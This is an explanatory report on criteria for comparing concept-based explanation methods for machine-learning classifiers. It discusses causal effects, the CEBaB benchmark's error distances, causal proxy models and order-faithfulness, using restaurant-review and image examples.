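# Criteria for Comparing Concept-Based Explanation Methods

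## What concept-based explanations claim and why they are hard to compare

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people already have words for. For example, a neural network that predicts a star rating from a restaurant review works on long lists of numbers, and an engineer could print them all without learning why the review got four stars. A concept-based explanation shows how much the quality of the food or the manners of the staff affected the rating. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing such explanations, mostly for image and text classifiers. These methods often produce conflicting results, and researchers have not settled how to choose between them.

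A concept is a human-interpretable property of an input that can take different values. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers rewrote one aspect at a time, describes each review by four concepts: food, ambiance, service and noise. Each concept is positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the text does not express it. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars out of five. A concept does not reduce to particular words. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) points out that a classifier can probably still identify the politician a news article is about even if one deletes the politician's name.

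The explained model is the model whose behaviour is in question, here a classifier that returns a probability for each of the five star ratings. Explaining its output by the food means claiming how that output would change if the review described the food differently and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the classifier gives the lobster review a 60 per cent probability of four stars, but would give it 10 per cent if the review said the lobster was terrible. A correct explanation in terms of food would predict that drop of 50 percentage points, along with the rises in the probabilities of the lower ratings.

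That is a local explanation, since it concerns one input. A global explanation concerns all inputs, or all inputs of one class, such as how much food matters to this classifier in general. The two can differ. Service might have little effect on average but still decide the rating of a review whose only complaint is about the waiter. Abraham and colleagues base their main measure on local effects because they think the most practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, prefer global explanations for judging whether a model is robust enough to deploy.

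### What the methods return

The simplest method takes the classifier's average output over all reviews that criticise the food and its average over all reviews that praise it, and subtracts one from the other. S-Learner, a slightly more refined method from the statistics of treatment effects, fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels alone. To explain the lobster review, it takes the difference between the regression's predictions for the review's original labels and for the same labels with food changed to negative.

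Other methods use the internal representation that a neural network computes from its input before producing an output. This representation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect examples that show a concept, such as striped things, and random examples for contrast. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points and call the direction perpendicular to the boundary the "concept activation vector". Their method, TCAV, returns the fraction of a class's inputs, such as zebra photographs, for which a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class.

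ConceptSHAP starts from a whole set of concepts. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines the set's completeness as how much of the model's accuracy remains when only the concepts are available. ConceptSHAP divides this completeness among the concepts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each concept's credit is a weighted average of what it adds when it joins each possible subset of the others.

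Erasure methods remove a concept from the representation and record how the output changes. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects away the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats. LEACE uses a single formula to remove all linearly encoded information about the concept while disturbing the other directions as little as possible. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) includes LEACE in a newer benchmark. CausaLM instead retrains a copy of the language model. An adversarial training task makes the copy "forget" one concept while another task preserves chosen control concepts. The explanation is the difference between the predictions from the original and retrained representations.

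Matching does not require access to the classifier's internals. It searches a set of real reviews for one that resembles the lobster review but criticizes the food, then compares the classifier's outputs on the two. Resemblance can mean similar wording or the same values on the other concepts. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) also try a more direct method, prompting a large language model to rewrite the review so that it criticizes the food. They report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster.

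Most of these methods need concepts that someone has already named, but Yeh and colleagues designed ConceptSHAP to score concepts they discover without labels. They find these concepts by learning vectors that are sufficient to recover the model's predictions. ACE, another discovery method, cuts images into segments and clusters them. A person then has to look at the results and decide what they depict. Abraham and colleagues, and later Toker and colleagues, avoided that step by using ConceptSHAP to score concepts they had already named.

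The table sets out what each method returns in its usual form.

| Method | Output | Scope | Concept change it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Change in each class probability | Global | Any |
| S-Learner | Change in each class probability, according to a regression | Local | Any |
| TCAV | Fraction between 0 and 1 for each class | Global | None in particular |
| ConceptSHAP | Share of a completeness score | Global | None in particular |
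| INLP, LEACE | Change in each class probability | Local | Removal only |
| CausaLM | Change in each class probability | Global, by averaging local changes | Removal only |
| Matching, language-model counterfactuals | Change in each class probability | Local | Any |
| Concept discovery | Unnamed vectors or clusters | Global | None in particular |

A TCAV score of 0.8 for food and a change of 0.8 in a probability measure different things. Ranking the methods together therefore requires converting some of their scores, which changes what those scores measure. Abraham and colleagues replaced TCAV's fraction with the underlying sensitivities, scaled to between −1 and 1 with a hyperbolic tangent, and replaced the accuracies in ConceptSHAP with class probabilities. Kim and colleagues had allowed for a version of TCAV that takes magnitudes into account, so the change to TCAV has some justification.

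But the concept vectors in this adaptation separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that do not, without distinguishing praise from complaints. For a given review, the converted TCAV returns the same numbers whether an edit changes the food from good to bad or removes any mention of it. In the toy example, those two edits lead to different ratings, two stars when the lobster is terrible and three when it isn't mentioned. If a converted method does badly, the conversion may be partly responsible.

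Toker and colleagues were more selective, scoring ConceptSHAP only as a global method and applying LEACE only to a dataset about diseases, where a symptom can be absent. By contrast, erasing an applicant's gender from a CV does not correspond to changing it to another gender.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Methods that share a unit can still disagree because some measure correlations and others try to measure causal effects. Suppose good food and good service tend to go together because well-run restaurants get both right. Management quality is then a confounder. It influences both, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other.

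Now suppose a classifier gives five stars when a review praises the food and two when it does not, and service has no influence on the rating. If nine in ten reviews that praise the service also praise the food, and only one in ten that criticise the service do, the average rating is 4.7 with good service and 2.3 with bad. Comparing the averages gives service an estimated effect of 2.4 stars, although its true effect is zero, and collecting more reviews of the same sort will not correct the error. Feder and colleagues make the general point that when two concepts are strongly correlated, a method that considers only correlations cannot indicate whether the first, the second or both cause the prediction.

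Computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses the missing distinction between observing a value and setting it. Conditioning on "food = negative" selects the reviews in which the food is bad, along with whatever else tends to be bad in them. The notation do(food = negative) means setting the food to bad by intervention while leaving its background causes unchanged. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. Selecting photographs without cars changes much else about the street, whereas editing the cars out of a bicycle photograph shows whether the classifier's output depends on them.

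Goyal and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they could intervene exactly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images where 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so colour had no effect, yet TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. They suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused this. TCAV's counting only the signs of sensitivities may also have contributed, since even tiny sensitivities can then produce a perfect score. Someone who relied on TCAV here would have looked for a colour bias that the network did not have.

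A mediator, a variable through which a concept exerts part of its effect, creates a different problem. In the CV-screening data of Toker and colleagues, an applicant's gender affects the quality label only through variables such as education and work experience. If the applicant's gender changes, letting these variables change accordingly gives the total effect, while holding them fixed gives the direct effect. Two explanations with different numbers may therefore both be right, because they measure different effects. The choice of effect is built into each method, though not always explicitly. Gat and colleagues tell the language model to keep confounders fixed and can warn it that mediators may change, whereas matching on the values of every other concept also holds the mediators fixed.

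### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose that, according to an explanation of the lobster review, good food and decor raised the rating and rude service lowered it. Most diners would accept this explanation, and would accept it just as readily if the classifier only counted flattering adjectives.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the way the model reaches its output. The worst case it describes is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

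They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well people work with an explanation. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation marks when it was wrong, users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights. They would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. The system is fictional, but the argument applies whenever there is some correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right.

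This distinction also explains why there are no correct answers to check explanations against. Researchers can test an image classifier by asking people what is in the pictures, but nobody can write down in the same way why a network gave a review four stars. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Annotators would tend to give the reasons the model *should* have had, but wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Researchers can still observe what the model does when a concept changes, but this requires a review of the same restaurant visit with, for example, bad lobster instead of good, and ordinary data do not contain one.

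Researchers tested their own methods by criteria they chose themselves. Kim and colleagues sorted images by their concept vectors to see whether the order looked sensible, and built a dataset with an approximate ground truth. Yeh and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with known concepts, user studies and the completeness score they had just defined. Feder and colleagues created four datasets for CausaLM, three of them with counterfactual examples. This is much closer to a real test, but it was still designed around a single method. Gat and colleagues list sensitivity, consistency, robustness and several other properties that have been used as substitutes for faithfulness, and note that no formal definition of faithfulness is generally accepted.

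According to Abraham and colleagues, studies that compared several methods have mostly correlated the methods' results with one another. Such agreement is weak evidence that the methods are accurate, because two methods that both wrongly treat correlation as influence will agree about the service in the example above.

### What would make a metric natural

Abraham and colleagues sought to establish "natural metrics" for comparing explanation methods. Their main metric is the average distance between the effects an explanation predicts and the effects they measure. They never define "natural", and their practice leaves its meaning rather open, since they compute the distance in three ways and say that the best choice depends on whether the user cares more about the direction of an effect or its size.

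The conditions below are therefore this report's proposal, not that of Abraham and colleagues. A criterion should test what the explanation claims. A method meant only to rank concepts by importance should not be faulted for missing the exact change in a probability, but a correct ranking is not enough for a method meant to give that change. A criterion should also apply to different kinds of methods so that they can be compared. These two requirements are in tension, as the conversion of TCAV shows, because a criterion that covers a wider range of methods is more likely to test some of them on claims their inventors did not make.

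The remaining condition is that the reference an explanation is scored against must not come from the method under test. Completeness is therefore a problematic reference for a method that chooses its concepts to maximise completeness. Measured effects are better in this respect because they come from changing the input and observing how the explained model's output changes. People can write the changed review without breaking Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, since they don't judge the explanation.

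Even so, a reference can be only partly independent of the method it is used to test. Gat and colleagues proposed explaining models with counterfactuals written by language models, and in the same paper they had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write the reference counterfactuals for a second benchmark. The method and its reference might then agree because language models edit texts in similar ways, regardless of how the explained model behaves.

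## Agreement with measured effects of changing a concept

A concept-based explanation claims that a concept influences the model's output, which means that the output would change if the concept changed. The better of two explanations is therefore the one that better predicts this change. Checking the predictions does not require knowledge of the model's internals.

Gat and colleagues rely on the first premise when they set aside methods that only look for what a model's representation contains. A network can encode whether a review mentions the waiter and never use that information for the rating. They also prove that methods using only observed data, without intervention, will sometimes fail. The proof constructs two situations that such a method cannot distinguish from the data, although a hidden confounder reverses which of two changes has the larger effect. The method returns the same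 explanation in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

The second premise is more open to doubt. Suppose a classifier gives five stars whenever a review praises the food or the service, and a particular review praises both. Making only the food or only the service bad wouldn't change the rating, so by this test neither concept influenced it. Yet the review would have lost stars if both had been bad. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The test correctly measures the effect of changing each concept alone, but not the effect of changing both together. ConceptSHAP makes claims about several concepts at once, because it considers every subset of the concepts, and a benchmark that changes one concept at a time cannot check those claims.

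### Individual, average and absolute effects

Goyal and colleagues introduced the causal concept effect (CaCE). For a change of concept *C* from value *c* to value *c′*, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)]$$

where *f*(*X*) is the explained model's output for an input *X* and 𝔼 is the average over inputs. The output contains a probability for each class, so the effect is a list with one number per class, and these numbers add up to zero. CaCE answers a question about the classifier in general, such as how its output would change, across all restaurant visits, if the food were bad instead of good. The definition assumes that one can change a concept and leave the others alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts are mutually exclusive.

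The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) answers the same question for one actual input:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)] - f(x)$$

Here *u* stands for the circumstances that led to review *x*, meaning the particular guest, evening and restaurant. The formula still averages because the same guest could have described the same bad lobster in many ways. In practice, researchers have a single rewritten review *x′* and use *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) as the estimate.

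Someone who only wants to know how much the food matters, in whichever direction, needs the absolute causal concept effect:

$$\mathrm{ACaCE}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\{c,c'\}} \left|\mathrm{CaCE}(c \to c')\right|$$

The sum runs over the *n* pairs of values that the concept can take. It would be meaningless without the absolute value, because the effect of going from good food to bad is exactly minus the effect of going from bad to good. Abraham and colleagues report average effects for a classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, using only the star rating with the highest predicted probability. Changing the food from negative to positive raises the rating by 1.90 stars, from negative to unknown raises it by 1.00, and from positive to unknown lowers it by 0.82. The absolute effect of food is therefore about 1.24 stars. The same calculation gives 0.92 for service, 0.85 for ambiance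 and 0.47 for noise.

The error distance compares an explanation method *E* with the individual effects:

$$\mathrm{Error}(E) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathrm{dist}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; E(x, c \to c')\big)$$

*D* is a set of reviews paired with their rewritten versions, and dist is some measure of how far apart two lists of numbers are. A lower error is better. Abraham and colleagues also define errors for the average and the absolute effects, but do not score any method on them. The choice of error matters because errors can cancel in an average. A method that overstated the effect of food by one star on half the reviews and understated it by one star on the other half would get the average exactly right despite being wrong about every review.

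### How far off correlations can be

Goyal and colleagues tested many cases besides the bar images described in the previous section, where colour had no effect but TCAV gave it the maximum score. They trained classifiers on several kinds of images and varied how often a concept appeared in each of two classes. The concept was the colour red for the bars, an object pasted into the scene for photographs of bathrooms and showers, and blonde hair for photographs of women and men. They then compared the measured effect of changing each concept with its TCAV score and with the difference of averages, which involves no intervention.

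| Images | Share with the concept in each class | Measured effect | Difference of averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms and showers | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

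Both correlational scores are too high in every row. The 0.21 in the first row reflects the dataset and would be the same for any accurate classifier. If the two classes are equally large, 60 per cent of the red bars and 40 per cent of the green bars are horizontal. A classifier that ignores colour and is always right will therefore answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars than for green ones.

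The comparison with TCAV is looser because of its different unit. The difference of averages has no such excuse.

The networks did sometimes use the concept. Colour had no effect when 90 per cent of the bars in each class shared a colour, but at 98 per cent its measured effect was 0.47. The network began to rely on colour somewhere between these two levels. The correlation between colour and class could not have revealed this change, because it is strong in both cases.

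The figures for faces deserve less confidence than the others because the reference itself came from generated images. Goyal and colleagues could repaint a bar or paste an object exactly, but they could not do the same with a celebrity's hair, so they used StarGAN, a network that edits photographs. Their own method also generates the missing images, using a model trained on the classifier's training data. When this model generated both images of a pair from scratch, the estimated effect of colour in the 99 per cent case was 0.59, against a true 0.58, but the estimate fell to 0.30 when the model had to produce the counterpart of an actual image, as a local explanation requires.

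### Three distances and what their average hides

Abraham and colleagues compute the error with three different distances. For a measured effect *a* and a predicted effect *b*, they are

$$\mathrm{cosine} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad \mathrm{L2} = \|a-b\|, \qquad \mathrm{norm\ difference} = \big|\,\|a\| - \|b\|\,\big|$$

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine distance runs from 0 to 2 and considers only direction, that is, which classes gain and which lose and in what proportion. The norm difference considers only the overall size of the effect. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance and depends on both.

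For example, a classifier might sort reviews into positive, neutral and negative. Editing one review to describe better food raises the probability of "positive" by 0.5, lowers that of "negative" by 0.5 and leaves that of "neutral" unchanged, so the true effect is (0.5, 0, −0.5). Three explanations each make a different mistake in predicting this effect.

| Explanation | Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
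|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0, −0.1) | **0** | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| B | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 1.41 | **0** |
| C | (0.5, −0.25, −0.25) | 0.13 | **0.35** | 0.09 |

A different explanation scores best under each distance. A gets the direction exactly right but predicts an effect five times too small. C predicts the right gain for "positive" but subtracts half of it from the wrong class. B predicts that better food makes the review less likely to count as positive, yet it scores perfectly on the norm difference. The norm difference therefore can't be the only test for an explanation that includes a direction, although it would be enough for one that only measures how much a concept matters.

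The cosine is undefined when either effect is zero, because the formula then divides by zero. An explanation that correctly attributed no effect to colour in the bar classifier would therefore get no credit, unless the scorer adopted a special rule for this case.

Toker and colleagues avoid choosing among the three by reporting their mean as a single error distance. In the example, the mean is 0.19 for C, 0.38 for A and 1.14 for B, which is a sensible order. Suppose there is a fourth explanation, (0.5, −0.5, 0), in which the whole gain for "positive" comes from "neutral" and the probability of "negative" doesn't change. Its distances are 0.5, 0.71 and 0, so its mean is 0.40, practically the same as A's. Yet a user who wants to know which way the output moves should prefer A by a wide margin, while one who wants to know whether food has a large or small influence should prefer the fourth.

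The mean of the three distances also contains weights that no one chose. L2 depends on both direction and size, which cosine and norm difference already measure, so each counts twice. The distances also have different ranges in practice. On CEBaB's five-star task with BERT as the explained model, a random explainer that subtracts one random set of probabilities from another scores 1.00 on cosine, 0.94 on L2 and 0.67 on norm difference. Reporting the three separately takes more table space, but lets readers use the one that fits their purpose.

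### CEBaB's data and results

To get the pairs of reviews needed for these distances, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. The crowdworkers' edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for the four concepts, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor intended. Workers agreed less on the ratings, but a majority still chose the same star rating for 88 per cent of the texts.

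Abraham and colleagues used a training set of 1,755 texts with only one text from each family of edits, and they kept whole families together when they divided the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a classifier or an explanation method could learn the effects directly by comparing a review with its edited versions, which no ordinary dataset would allow. The explained models were three pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and an LSTM, an older kind of network.

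They added a deliberately simple form of matching as a baseline. To predict what happens if the lobster becomes terrible, it randomly picks a real review with the desired labels (bad food, good ambiance, bad service, no mention of noise). A separate classifier provides the labels. The table gives the errors for BERT on the five-star task. Its last column, calculated from the other three, shows the effect of averaging them.

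| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review with the desired labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | **0.44** | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | **0.74** | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | **0.59** | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference of averages | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV, converted | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random explainer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
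| ConceptSHAP, converted | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude, fairly, that the sampled review is the best method overall and that this reflects poorly on the others. They count INLP's lead of 0.02 on cosine as a tie because it is smaller than the variation between training runs. But "best overall" summarizes three different rankings. S-Learner has the lowest L2 distance for all four explained models on the five-star task. When the classifier only has to tell good reviews from bad ones, the L2 order reverses, with 0.19 for the sampled review and 0.31 for S-Learner when explaining BERT. INLP's good cosine score also doesn't hold for every model, since on GPT-2 it is 1.00, no better than random.

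Some of the scores also suggest that L2 distance penalises explanations too lightly for predicting little or no change. If an explanation always predicted no change, its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the average size of the true effects. TCAV's are close to each other, at 0.82 and 0.78, and its cosine is at chance level, so its converted scores were probably near zero. If so, an explanation that always predicted no change would get about 0.8 on L2, as good as the sampled review.

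The cosine distance can also give good scores to crude baselines. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tried a baseline that picks a random training review without looking at its labels. For BERT it scored 0.53 on cosine, better than every method in the table. They also report that a network with random initial weights scored 0.52 as an explainer, though it was almost useless at rating reviews, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.08.

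The likely reason is that these baselines all subtract the classifier's output for the original review, as the true effect does. If the classifier is 90 per cent sure of four stars, nearly any other output will have a lower probability for four stars, so the prediction points partly in the right direction even if it uses no information about the food. S-Learner and the difference of averages don't subtract that output, so they don't get this advantage. A cosine of 0.59 or 0.61 therefore looks respectable next to the random explainer's 1.00 but rather poor next to 0.53. On norm difference, the random review (0.55) does much worse than the review with matching labels (0.44), which is some evidence that the labels help.

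### Training an explainer on counterfactuals

Wu and colleagues' main proposal was a causal proxy model, a second network that learns to imitate the explained model. When the proxy receives only a review, it should return the same output as the explained model. When it also receives a requested change, such as "food becomes negative", it should return the explained model's output for the changed review. The explanation is the proxy's output for the requested change minus the explained model's output for the original review.

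One version appends the request to the text as an extra symbol. The other version reserves a part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept. To make the food negative, it replaces the food part with the corresponding part from another review in which the food is bad. Since this replacement is the proxy's only signal of the change, training forces it to store its information about the food in that part.

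Both versions need pairs of reviews for training, and Wu and colleagues compared two sources: 19,684 pairs from CEBaB's human edits, and 74,574 pairs sampled from the 1,755 unedited training texts by matching reviews whose labels differ in only one concept. For BERT, the version with the extra symbol had the following errors, shown next to the best result of any method in the original benchmark.

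| | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2022 result on each distance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Proxy, sampled pairs | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, human edits | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the proxy learned from edits by the same pool of crowdworkers who produced the test pairs, while the 2022 methods saw no edits. The row above it is fairer, because sampled pairs require only concept labels, and the proxy still does better on all three distances. More data alone would not have been enough, since S-Learner's L2 distance only went from 0.74 to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues added the human edits to its training examples.

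They also asked GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, to rewrite each test review based on some examples, and ran the explained model on the rewritten review. With human edits as examples, this method came very close to the proxies. For RoBERTa, it scored 0.39 on cosine, 0.48 on L2 and 0.28 on norm difference, while the proxy with reserved parts scored 0.39, 0.47 and 0.29. With sampled pairs as examples, GPT-3's cosine score rose to 0.53, a worse result, so the method depends on good examples.

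Gat and colleagues object that each explained model needs its own proxy, so comparing several models takes a lot of resources. A more basic worry is that the proxy is as opaque as the model it explains. The error distance doesn't capture this because it only measures the accuracy of the predicted effects. A user reliably learns that bad food would lower the review's rating by two stars, but nothing about how the classifier reaches that result. This is not a defect in a criterion derived from the two premises above, but some people expect more from an explanation.

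Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original model because it rates reviews about equally well. The proxy with reserved parts also predicts its own behaviour better, with its L2 distance falling from 0.47 to 0.37 when it replaces RoBERTa. The explanation then concerns the proxy, which is fine as long as the proxy makes the decisions.

### The classifier's effects and the diners'

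CEBaB contains human ratings for both members of each pair, so one can measure a concept's effect on people as well as its effect on a classifier. When service changes from negative to positive, the human ratings rise by 0.98 stars on average, and the BERT classifier's rating rises by 1.42. For ambiance, the figures are 0.93 and 1.27. The gaps are much smaller for food (1.84 and 1.90) and noise (0.72 and 0.75).

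Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, and their order is the same. But an explanation of the classifier has to predict the classifier's own effect for service, which is 1.42. A prediction of 0.98 would be wrong about the model because it matches the effect for diners, even if it sounds reasonable to someone who knows restaurants. The classifier reacts to service about 45 per cent more strongly than people do, and an explanation that moved towards the human figure would hide this difference.

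An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that the error distance enforces this distinction only weakly. They built one explainer that always predicts the average measured effect of the requested change on the classifier, and another that predicts the average effect on the human ratings and does not use the classifier. When measured with the human edits for BERT, the first scored 0.69 on cosine, 0.80 on L2 and 0.64 on norm difference, and the second scored 0.69, 0.81 and 0.62.

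An explanation with no information about the model therefore did as well as one that was right about the model on average. This can happen when the classifier has learned its task well and the variation between individual reviews is much larger than the gap between the two averages. A benchmark would separate the two explanations better if it included models known to differ from the human ratings. One way to get such models is to train them on deliberately skewed data, as Goyal and colleagues did with images.

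### Was the comparison fair?

Abraham and colleagues attribute part of the ranking to differences in the information each method received. The sampled review and S-Learner receive the change at issue and predicted labels for every concept in the review. The difference of averages receives only the change, and TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP receive neither.

One can calculate this handicap for some reviews. If a review doesn't mention the food, a method that doesn't receive the direction of the change as input must make the same prediction for adding praise of the food as for adding a complaint about it. If the two true effects are exact opposites, the prediction's cosine distances from them always add up to 2. Their average is therefore 1, the score of a random guess, however well the method captures the classifier's behavior.

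Still, unequal information cannot explain all of the results. INLP had no more information than TCAV, yet it scored 0.59 on cosine for BERT where TCAV scored 1.00. For a review that praises the food, both possible changes are for the worse, so even a method that isn't given the direction could get it roughly right. In practice, the person asking also usually has the concept labels and knows the direction of the change, and a method that can't use this information is less useful for that reason. The table therefore ranks methods together with the information they use. Testing whether the idea behind one method is better than the idea behind another requires comparing methods with equal access to information.

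The other complaint is that some methods were scored on effects they were not designed to estimate. CausaLM and INLP can estimate only removals, which make up eight of CEBaB's 24 possible changes, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP were tested only in converted form.

Global methods are at a similar disadvantage, which Wu and colleagues' experiment measures. The difference of averages scored 0.72 on cosine, 0.82 on L2 and 0.62 on norm difference. The explainer that used the *measured* average effects scored 0.69, 0.80 and 0.64. A perfect global explanation would therefore have done hardly any better than the difference of averages. The difference of averages lost its place in the ranking mostly because it gives every review the same answer. Its confusion of correlation with causation, which was so damaging on the biased images, had little effect here.

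Users will ask about changes from bad food to good, and they ought to know if a method can't answer. But a single score doesn't distinguish a method that can't answer from one that answers wrongly. Researchers can fix this by choosing the reference effect to match what each method claims to estimate. They can score erasure methods on removals only, global methods against CaCE, and methods that give one unsigned number per concept against ACaCE, for which Abraham and colleagues had already written down the formulas. The complaint therefore counts against the 2022 ranking, but not against measuring effects. It also doesn't apply to S-Learner, which was built to estimate the effect of a specific change on a specific case. S-Learner had all the available information, yet a randomly chosen review with the right labels matched or beat it on two of the three distances.

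## Agreement on which concept matters more

The error distance only suits explanations that predict changes in the model's output, and users often need less than that. Someone checking a hiring model may just want to know whether gender matters more to it than experience, and a correct ranking is enough to answer this. Gat and colleagues turned this weaker requirement into a criterion they call order-faithfulness. An explanation method *S* is order-faithful if, for two concept changes,

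$$\mathbb{E}[S(c_1 \to c_1')] > \mathbb{E}[S(c_2 \to c_2')] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}(c_1 \to c_1') > \mathrm{CaCE}(c_2 \to c_2')$$

In words, the method scores one change above another if and only if the first has the larger true average effect. The two changes can be to different concepts or to the same one. The averages on the left are over the datasets the method might be given, so one unlucky sample doesn't count against the method.

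Checking whether methods agree on which concept matters more suits methods whose scores have no natural unit, because multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change their order. Suppose better food raises the probability that a classifier calls a review positive by 0.30, and better service raises it by 0.25. A method meets this criterion if it scores food above service.

| | Food | Service | Mean error | Order |
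|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.30 | 0.25 | | |
| First method | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.035 | Wrong |
| Second method | 3 | 1 | 1.725 | Right |

The second method ranks the concepts correctly but fails completely at predicting effects, since a probability can't rise by 3. The first method is nearly right about both effects but fails the criterion. Gat and colleagues consider order-faithfulness necessary for faithfulness. That seems too strict here, since the first method would be more useful to most users, while the second makes food look three times as important as service when it is actually 1.2 times as important.

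The example also shows the criterion's main weakness, which is that it penalizes a swap between nearly equal effects as much as one between very unequal effects. Suppose explanations rank CEBaB's four concepts by their absolute effects on the BERT classifier. An explanation that swaps service and ambiance gets five of the six pairs right, as does one that swaps ambiance and noise. But the effects differ by 0.07 stars in the first pair and by 0.38 in the second.

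One remedy would be to weight each pair of concepts by the difference between their true effects. The two explanations would then score 0.97 and 0.84 instead of 0.83 each. An explanation's concept scores would still not need a unit, because the weights come only from the reference.

### Signed and absolute importance

Order-faithfulness compares signed effects, so a larger effect is not necessarily a more important one. For the BERT classifier, removing praise of the food lowers the rating by 0.82 stars, and turning the praise into a complaint lowers it by 1.90. The second change matters more, but an order-faithful method must score it lower because −1.90 is less than −0.82. A method that returned only the sizes of the effects, 0.82 and 1.90, would not be order-faithful.

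Methods that return one unsigned number per concept can't do better than chance on signed effects. Suppose going from bad to good has a larger effect for food than for service. Going from good to bad then has a smaller (more negative) effect for food than for service. A method that gives each concept the same score in both directions will get one of these comparisons right and the other wrong. Taken literally, the definition is therefore useless for TCAV and ConceptSHAP, although a criterion based on order is most needed for methods whose scores have no unit.

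Comparing absolute effects solves this problem but loses their direction. Gender would then count as equally important for a hiring model that favours women and one that favours men to the same extent.

### The theorem and its premise

Gat and colleagues proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Their theorem also includes the result mentioned in the previous section, that methods using only observed data sometimes fail.

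The first half follows almost directly from their definitions. They call a text an approximate counterfactual if the model's output on it equals the output on the true counterfactual plus an error that is zero on average. When the method averages the differences in output over many texts, these errors cancel, and the expected explanation is exactly the CaCE. Since the method gets every average effect right, it also ranks them correctly.

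The second half relies on a hidden confounder. In the earlier example, where the effects are 0.30 for food and 0.25 for service, the food could be bad exactly when the kitchen is having a bad night, which the data do not record. A second classifier could add 0.10 to the original classifier's output when the food is bad and subtract 0.10 when the kitchen is having a bad night. These changes always cancel out in ordinary data, so both classifiers give every review the same output. A method that uses only the reviews, the outputs and the concept labels will therefore return the same explanation for both.

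An intervention on the food, however, leaves the kitchen as it was. Making the food good now removes the bonus of 0.10 for bad food, so the effect of food falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while that of service stays at 0.25. The true order has reversed and the explanation has not. The general construction replaces 0.10 with twice the gap *d* between the two effects:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{food is bad}] - 2d \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{kitchen has a bad night}]$$

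The appendix has the two signs reversed. This would raise the effect of food to 0.40 without changing the order, but swapping them fixes the proof.

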